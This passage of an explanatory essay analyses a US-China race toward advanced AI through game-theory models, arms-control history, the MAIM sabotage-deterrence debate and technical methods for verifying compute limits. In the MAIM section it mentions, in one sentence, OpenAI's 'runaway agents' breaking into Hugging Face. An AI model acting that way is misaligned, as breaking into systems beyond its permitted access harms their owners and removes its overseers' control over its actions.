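Two governments can end up racing even when both would prefer joint restraint. Each may fear that the other will cheat, or may be unwilling to reveal enough to prove its own compliance. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when these problems are enough to cause a race.

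### Holding back or racing

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race toward much more capable models or hold back. If only one races, the chance of a disaster that hurts both is p. If both race, they have less time for safety work, so the chance rises to q. Each country loses 20 points in a disaster, whoever causes it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Payoff | If p = 0.05 and q = 0.10 | If p = 0.15 and q = 0.25 |
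| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Racing alone | 8 − 20p | 7 | 5 |
| Holding back alone | 1 − 20p | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 4 − 20q each | 2 each | −1 each |

At the lower risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the US gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it because each side would gain by breaking them.

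At the higher risk, racing alone pays only 5, so neither country wants to leave a joint agreement that the other is keeping. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, since −1 beats −2. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and trust determines which one happens. If t is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

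6t − 2(1 − t) > 5t − (1 − t), or t > 0.5

Each government therefore has to think the other is more likely than not to hold back.

The game changes at p = 0.10, where racing alone yields exactly 6. If p is lower, an agreement needs penalties or some other way to make cheating unattractive, whereas reassurance may be enough if p is higher.

### Why both sides have to see the risk

Now suppose Beijing puts p at 15% and q at 25%, while Washington puts them at 5% and 10%. Washington races whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it races too, even though it would much prefer joint restraint. So one alarmed government is not enough for joint restraint, and two alarmed governments may still race if neither knows the other is alarmed. Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax" gives Beijing a reason to expect a race.

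A warning from a rival is easy to dismiss because the rival benefits if you slow down, and Beijing treated Amodei's call for a slowdown in much this way. Evidence that both sides helped to produce is harder to dismiss, which is a good argument for joint testing and scientific panels. Such evidence would not necessarily lead to restraint, though. If the tests convinced both governments that the risk was small, they would have more reason to race.

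The game treats each country as one decision-maker, although American companies also race each other, and it offers no option between racing and holding back. It is also played only once. If the two sides played the low-risk version repeatedly and discovered cheating after one round, a country that cheated would gain 1 point once and then lose 4 in every later round, so restraint could last. But a government that expects the winner to gain permanent dominance has little reason to fear punishment in later rounds.

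The two countries are also not equally placed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled a leader and a follower who each choose between pausing and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. If a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, each side would pause if it expected the other to pause. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser gets 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits makes restraint easier.

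When the gap is large, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower prefers to race to catch up. Trust would not help in that case, because the follower would race even if it were sure the leader had paused.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see the risk. But much of their evidence is open letters, polls and government steps from 2023 and 2024, and the American government has since become less willing to accept international limits. Public concern has not yet moved its policy toward a moratorium.

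### When knowing more makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take. A team's score is its skill minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. Each team also has a level of enmity, which measures how much it minds another team succeeding. At the maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

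The table applies the formulas to two teams. Enmity is 1 for fierce rivals and 0.5 for milder ones. Skill ranges from 0 to 2 when it matters a lot and from 0 to 0.5 when it matters little, while care always ranges from 0 to 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fierce rivals, skill matters a lot | 0% | 33% | 42% |
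| Milder rivals, skill matters a lot | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Milder rivals, skill matters little | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, have less reason to gamble. The exception is in the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is low. There, it is safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own, because a team with a clear lead can see that it has time to be careful. Adding teams usually raises the risk. When five teams are fierce rivals and skill matters a lot, the risk is 60% even if no team knows anyone's skill.

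This result doesn't rule out inspections, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and they learn how capable their rivals are, not whether those rivals are keeping a promise. An inspector could report that a developer stayed under a limit without reporting how good its AI system is. The result is more worrying for today's public rankings, which put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also damage trust, so hiding everything would make an agreement harder to reach.

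### Relative gains

Governments want to do well themselves, but they also want to do better than their rivals, because a rival can turn extra wealth or technology into military power. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains. An agreement that would make both sides richer may still fail because one would gain more than the other.

A small amount of this concern can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government subtracts a quarter of its rival's gains from its own, leaving the cost of a disaster unchanged because it falls on both. At p = 0.15, joint restraint is then worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, while racing alone is worth 8 − 0.25 − 3 = 4.75, so each side would rather race if the other holds back.

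Rivals who both want a deal can still disagree about its terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, identified by the strategist Thomas Schelling, between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish to do as well as possible for itself. Washington and Beijing could agree that a limit on training was desirable but disagree about where to set it. A low limit would preserve the lead of the side with the best models, while a high one would give the other side time to catch up.

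Unequal gains don't always prevent agreement, because the two sides may value different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. For AI, China might value access to chips more than the US values a few more months' lead, although Washington doesn't currently think so.

### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

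*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments so often refuse inspections that could ease fears of cheating. Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their government win a war. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

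In this model, some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, no matter how much that country stood to gain by cheating. A sufficiently thorough inspection would catch cheating at once, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

One theory of arms control predicts three outcomes. If governments can monitor each other well enough with spies and satellites, they can agree without inspections. If they can't, but inspections would do little harm, they can agree to inspections. Otherwise, they make no deal. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They did not limit aircraft, because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers and inspectors would have exposed how weak some countries' defenses were.

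Iraq shows that refusing inspectors does not prove guilt. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996, but he obstructed inspections that might help the United States overthrow him. The office that guarded him was also responsible for concealing the weapons programs. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. If China or the United States refused to admit inspectors to a laboratory, the other could easily make the same mistake.

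Some features of AI make this trade-off severe. Inspecting a frontier data center could expose company secrets, military work and customers' data. AI also has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for governments, which want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. On the other hand, the largest data centers are hard to hide, so a limit on them might need less intrusive inspection than a limit on the research done inside them.

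### The Baruch Plan: who disarms first?

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to put atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, including uranium mines, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

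The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, banning and destroying the bombs first and then setting up controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Relative gains explain much of the Baruch Plan's failure. The Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspection and stopped its own program while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to build more even after giving them up. Secrecy mattered too, because the authority's staff would have traveled all over a closed country. American officials came to share this worry. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report warning that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also disclose more American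 secrets.

A treaty that let American companies keep running their best models while Chinese companies stopped training new ones would repeat part of Baruch's mistake. But the American lead over China in AI is much smaller than the American nuclear lead over the Soviet Union was in 1946, so negotiators have a better chance of finding terms both countries can accept.

### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

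The Biological Weapons Convention was easy to sign because the United States had little to lose. President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the program, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

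The convention had no inspectors, which helped the Soviet program stay hidden and that suspicion survive. When negotiators tried to add inspections, the United States objected in 2001 that inspections would put biodefense work and company secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. This is an unusually bad case of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. A weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory, so finding one would take very intrusive inspections of places that have legitimate secrets.

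The Biological Weapons Convention still has some value because almost no government openly defends biological weapons, and a country caught making them suffers diplomatically. A ban on using AI to develop them might strengthen that norm, but it would be just as hard to enforce if nobody could check what governments did with their models.

### Missile limits: counting what both sides could see

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which had become good enough to count missile silos without anyone entering the other country. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. A cap on training compute would similarly push developers toward better algorithms, which the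 cap would not limit.

The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspectors because satellites could miss mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually realized they could not accept their own proposal because it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

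In the second round, negotiators narrowed the inspections. At the missile factory being inspected, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. The two governments still distrusted each other, but they had found a way to check for banned missiles while keeping most other information secret.

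The agreements were not permanent. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, a year after invading Ukraine. But War on the Rocks, a defense website, drew on a wider range of cases and concluded that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

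For AI, the missile agreements suggest starting with a few large, countable things, such as the biggest data centers. Small training runs, distillation and research into better algorithms look more like the biology case. (Whether inspectors could check a data center without learning too much is the subject of the next section.)

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. If the rival kept control of it, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other powers would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that discourages nuclear attack. (Schmidt is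 a former chief executive of Google, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.)

A government would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly hack a data center or its power supply, then bomb the buildings, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default. In the low-risk game above, the threat of these attacks would work by reducing the payoff from racing alone from 7 to less than 6.

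*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the very abilities that would trigger a pause, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. To avoid relying only on sabotaging rival projects, it recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. It also advises against fortifying data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable.

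Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, while AI development has no such line because a company can automate its research gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if rivals can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

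Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a usable line at the point where AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They expect the path from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough to respond. Threats can also work without exact lines, as when the United States leaves it unclear which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. This argument is fair for deliberate attacks but weaker for AI, because a developer may not know how close its own system is to a dangerous level.

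Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, raised two other objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and the threat might not deter anyone, since a country that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that mistaken attacks are a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's rules would reduce it. They also make the theory more plausible but less ambitious by adding that threats can make a racing country choose safer methods or spend more on protection, even if they don't stop it.

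Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They say this could change if AI were visibly accelerating its own development. Two of them warned earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that deterrence would depend on missile threats alone if developers learned to resist hacking and sabotage.

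In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the chance that this kind of deterrence would slow AI by at least six months comes out at about 25%. That combines a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then attack AI projects effectively, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are personal estimates, and the steps are not really independent, as Delaney partly acknowledges. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to fight back.

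Following the advice against strong fortification would also make data centers easier for a rival government to steal from, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping out a superpower is unrealistic. Accidents could also look like attacks. If OpenAI's runaway agents had broken into a Chinese developer instead of Hugging Face, and had done so during a crisis, Beijing might have assumed that Washington was carrying out its threat.

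Other strategists want to reduce the fear that drives such attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient so that conflict offers less advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and reassurance alongside resilience. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concerns rivals' fear that the first country with very powerful AI would use it to threaten their survival. Delaney notes that reassurance is difficult because a country with overwhelming power could ignore its earlier promises.

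MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what governments might do than as a plan they should adopt. If they come to fear a rival's AI project enough to sabotage it, they will have a strong reason to negotiate first.

### Can either side slow down alone?

American AI leaders have often said they cannot slow down because China will not. Graylin and Rosenwasser say Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis made this argument together at the World Economic Forum, and that it has since "collapsed." They point out that more than 700 generative AI models had completed China's compulsory filing process by the end of 2025. They also cite Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and Amodei's support in June 2026 for binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models.

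This evidence counts more strongly against some versions of the claim than others. China's filings show that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry, but not that it would limit how capable its models are. China slowed its own developers by turning down H200 chips, but it did so for reasons unrelated to safety. Amodei has accepted stricter tests at home, but his September slowdown still depended on coordination.

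The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 are more direct evidence. Neither company waited for China to pause too, and American models still led in December. A short pause by a company evidently need not end the American lead. These pauses don't show that the lead would survive a long one, since Chinese developers are only months behind, and Alibaba has announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

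An American slowdown might also slow China somewhat. If Chinese developers rely on distilling American models as much as US officials say, they would have less to copy when American companies released fewer new models, which would weaken Washington's argument for racing. If they rely on it less, as seems likely, China could keep advancing, though probably not at full speed while it remains short of chips.

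Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start. Washington can reduce that risk by slowing down for safety tests while it is ahead. The slowdown would have to be shorter, roughly, than the time China would need to catch up. To slow down for longer, Washington would need China to slow down too, and each government would want to know that the other had done so.

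## Could each side check that the other was complying?

With inspectors and satellites, each government could probably tell today whether the other's biggest data centers were switched off, but it could not tell what a running center was computing. Researchers have designed ways to check this and begun testing a few on real hardware, but no government could yet rely on them to enforce a limit on training.

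### What there is to check

Inspectors would want to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they are doing, and what the resulting models can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start with declarations. Each country declares its large groups of chips and how it uses them. The other side then has to confirm four things:

- the declared work happened as described;
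- it kept to the rules;
- the declared chips did no other large jobs;
- the declaration leaves out no large group of chips.

A verification system is about as reliable as its weakest part, because either side could cheat through a single gap. Baker and colleagues build theirs around chips rather than electricity, which everyone uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space.

Inspections can expose secrets, so most designs rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone who later sees the file can confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from the hash alone.

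### The first full scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described the first full system for checking rules on large training runs. It would work like this:

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
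3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect hashes of their snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the developer produces the matching training record. The two sides check together that this training would really have produced those weights.
5. Countries that make chips track each one from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips, inspecting 300 chips would turn up at least one of them about 95% of the time:

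1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This holds whether the company owns 100,000 chips or a million.

Shavit acknowledged several gaps. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. The scheme also does not cover small training runs, and it cannot stop copies of a finished model from spreading. Several of its steps depended on solving open technical problems, and much of the later research has tried to solve these problems or avoid them.

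### Counting chips and finding them

New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential printing machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that tracking chips through this supply chain would be technically sufficient today.

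Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips, although Epoch AI did not look for smaller sites.

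A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds is at most about 400 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods on American export controls first, since a later treaty could also use them.

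Each side could use satellites to look for undeclared data centers. A large AI data center gives off so much heat that it needs cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Below that, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

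Electricity records can help identify data centers, which draw steady power day and night. But aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the other country's utilities would have to share their records. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Inspectors could visit them all, even if the number is now several times higher.

### A worked example

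Suppose a developer wants to use 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in both Biden's abandoned rule and China's draft, to train a model in 100 days. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP a second but manages 40% of that in practice. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the developer needs

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

The site draws roughly 40 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten's simpler figure of 1 kilowatt per chip would give 29 megawatts.

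Either way, satellites would probably reveal the building, but a chip register might not reveal the 29,000 chips inside, because they are only about one in 700 of the world's total. The million or so chips unaccounted for could fill more than 30 such sites. For a site this size, a country would do better to look for buildings than to rely on sales records.

Better chips and training methods shrink the site needed to train an equally capable model:

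| Change | Chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Chips do twice the work for the same power | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| Training needs a third of the compute | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| Training needs a ninth of the compute | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Training needs a ninth, and chips do twice the work | 1,600 | 2.3 MW |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year. If that continues, the site would draw less than 10 megawatts in about 15 months, even if chips did not improve. Satellites would become much less useful if governments lowered the limit to keep up. They would already be much less useful under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a run of that size needs about 290 chips for 100 days and draws 0.4 megawatts.

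The most advanced models may stay visible for longer, because leading developers have kept using more chips. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification mainly as a way to watch the frontier. It would give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defenses before smaller developers could reproduce those abilities. Governments could gain more time by also restricting chip production, but at a high cost.

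### Seeing what the chips are doing

On-site inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers, install cameras and confirm that a machine is off. They can visit a data center during construction to make sure it matches its declared design, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. But they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. For that, they need measurements from devices inside or beside the chips.

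Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing. It runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, so two parties can trust it without seeing each other's data. Such a chip could in principle certify which model it trained and on what data, which would give a clearer view than any other method.

The feature is not secure enough yet. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the chip itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Washington would also have to trust Huawei's chips, and Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect any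 new on-chip mechanism to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

They think separate devices could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work. These devices don't need the most advanced factories, so the two countries could build and examine them together.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one design, a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving a data center. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind a random sample of the hashes and have a secure facility check it. The device should make it very hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, though it would not directly stop the computation. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

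Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested another approach by recording the current flowing into an AI chip. Software that had learned only from permitted work flagged nearly all the prohibited training, with one false alarm in about nine hours of permitted work. The method depends on an accurate recording of permitted work and has not yet been shown to work in a full data center.

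Larger trials have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, which combines recording traffic with re-running samples of the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team controls that test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo has an interest in presenting the field as promising, and a few racks hold far fewer than 29,000 chips.

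### Re-checking the records

Someone also has to compare the developer's records with what the chips did, without stealing the model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both countries would build and guard. The developer would send it encrypted records, approved software would check them against the hashes, and only the verdict would leave the center. The plan still needs much more work. Baker and colleagues say researchers also need better tests to tell genuine training records from fabricated ones.

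Cryptography may make it possible to check some of the work without re-running it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that an answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The proofs cover inference (running a finished model) but not training.

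This is still useful because an agreement could allow data centers to run approved models and do nothing else. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers such a rule arguably easier to verify than a training limit, which requires inspectors to measure the training that is still allowed. But Lui warns against relying on inference-only verification alone, since some training could continue only if inspectors could make that harder measurement. A complete pause on training may therefore be easier to verify than a partial one, though it would require much more of both countries.

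### Testing models without handing them over

In joint testing, the developer needs to keep its model's weights secret and the tester needs to keep its questions secret. Confidential computing can run the questions on the model without revealing either secret to the other side. The UK's AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

The pilot involved a friendly government and a willing company. Between the US and China, the tester would also need to know that the model it examined was the one the developer was using. Hashes and proofs like FlashProve's could help confirm this. The field is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to work on checking AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights.

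### People who would know

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centers. A treaty could give these workers regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report violations, and rewards for reporting them. Inspectors could also interview staff about a narrow set of agreed subjects, and each country would continue to spy on the other.

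These methods need no new technology, so governments could start using them quickly. They also help protect the technical checks, because tampering with chips or sensors would take accomplices who might talk. But nobody knows how well they would work against a cheating government, which could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. They will also become less reliable if AI does more of the research, since fewer people will know what a company is building.

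### How ready are the methods?

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registration | Who owns new chips | Feasible now if the chipmaking countries agree; older chips are a gap |
| Satellites | Where the largest sites are | Usable now, without the other side's consent |
| Power records | Which sites might be data centers | Usable if utilities cooperate |
| On-site inspection | What hardware is there and whether it is on | Usable once a country grants access |
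| Re-checked training records | How a developer trained a model | Designed, but key tests are missing |
| Devices beside chips | Whether actual use matches declared use | Prototypes and small pilots |
| Devices inside chips | Exactly what a chip ran | Early versions exist but are not secure enough |
| Confidential model tests | What a declared model can do | Tried in a pilot |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Could start soon; reliability unknown |

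In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on what data centers compute could not yet be verified, but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort and perhaps within a few years. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including fast-improving algorithms and training spread over many sites. Baker and colleagues, who were more cautious, thought states could eventually have six largely independent layers of checks, but that determined cheats could probably get past the technical checks until research had advanced a good deal. Neither report gives a probability of success.

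Little money has gone into verification research so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware methods in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the combined total would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such work, which suggests money may become less of a constraint.

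By December the tools for checking compliance still weren't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Better tools would later let them reopen for permitted work. Each side must trust the tools, so it is encouraging that Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study them together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that the methods vary in maturity and that mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing.

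An agreement to pause AI development could become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the world's computing power keeps growing. The later a country secretly resumed work, the faster it would reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In one version of the model, with verified safety research on both sides, the agreement holds until about month 25. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but cheaper checks would help an agreement last.

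### What compute checks miss

Even perfect knowledge of every large data center would leave gaps in verification, because more efficient training and distillation can both keep a capable model below a compute limit. Inspectors would have to examine training records to detect distillation, since counting chips can't show where the data came from.

Checks on training also come too late for weights that are already public. Shavit notes that people can run copied models on consumer hardware, and that policing this through the hardware would mean monitoring personal computers, which would be unacceptable.

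Testing a company's public products would also miss any stronger model that it used only internally, such as one helping its staff design the next model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to each purpose. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share used for making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Both countries would also have to agree on which research counts as making AI more capable.

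Limits on research itself are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so inspectors could watch not only the few leading experts but also the compute. It also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, which would make watching the experts less useful.

### Which agreements need the least checking?

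| Agreement | What each side must confirm | Could they check it now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning line | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Shared testing | That the tests are fair and the model is the real one | Partly |
| Shutdown of the largest data centers | That known sites are off and no large ones are hidden | Mostly |
| Pause on training, with approved models still running | What the chips at every large site are doing | No |
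| Cap on training | All of that, plus the size of each permitted run | No |

A warning line works without inspectors because a country that receives a warning can usually check its own systems for the problem. A country may stay silent about an embarrassing incident, but the other side is then no worse off than it was without the line. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American proposal of September 2026 also left out chip export controls, so neither government had to settle that dispute first.

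Shared testing requires more trust, but only about the models a developer chooses to submit. It can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that the developer has no other model.

A training cap has to cover everything either country might be doing, including at undeclared sites. Because verification tools are immature, MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. This would make the cap easier to enforce today, but until the tools improved, hospitals, businesses and researchers could lose access to many chips they were using legitimately.

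## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. They had also agreed, in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury secretary, the two presidents extended this idea to major military operations when they met in November 2026, though China's published account of the meeting doesn't mention it. None of these agreements is a treaty or limits what either country may build.

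### From unofficial talks to Geneva

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI before their governments did. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security, whose participants cannot commit their governments. Brookings (2026) says "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has kept it going, and that it lets people test ideas before governments settle their positions. Tech Policy Press credits it with helping to prepare the first official talks. The scientists' IDAIS meetings began in October 2023 with a proposal for a joint strategy on AI risks, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

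Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement or decisions, according to China-US Focus, although both governments said they were satisfied with the exchange of views.

The two sides came to the talks for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated AI mainly as a security risk to manage. Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The Chinese delegation also used the meeting to protest American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

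### The nuclear statement

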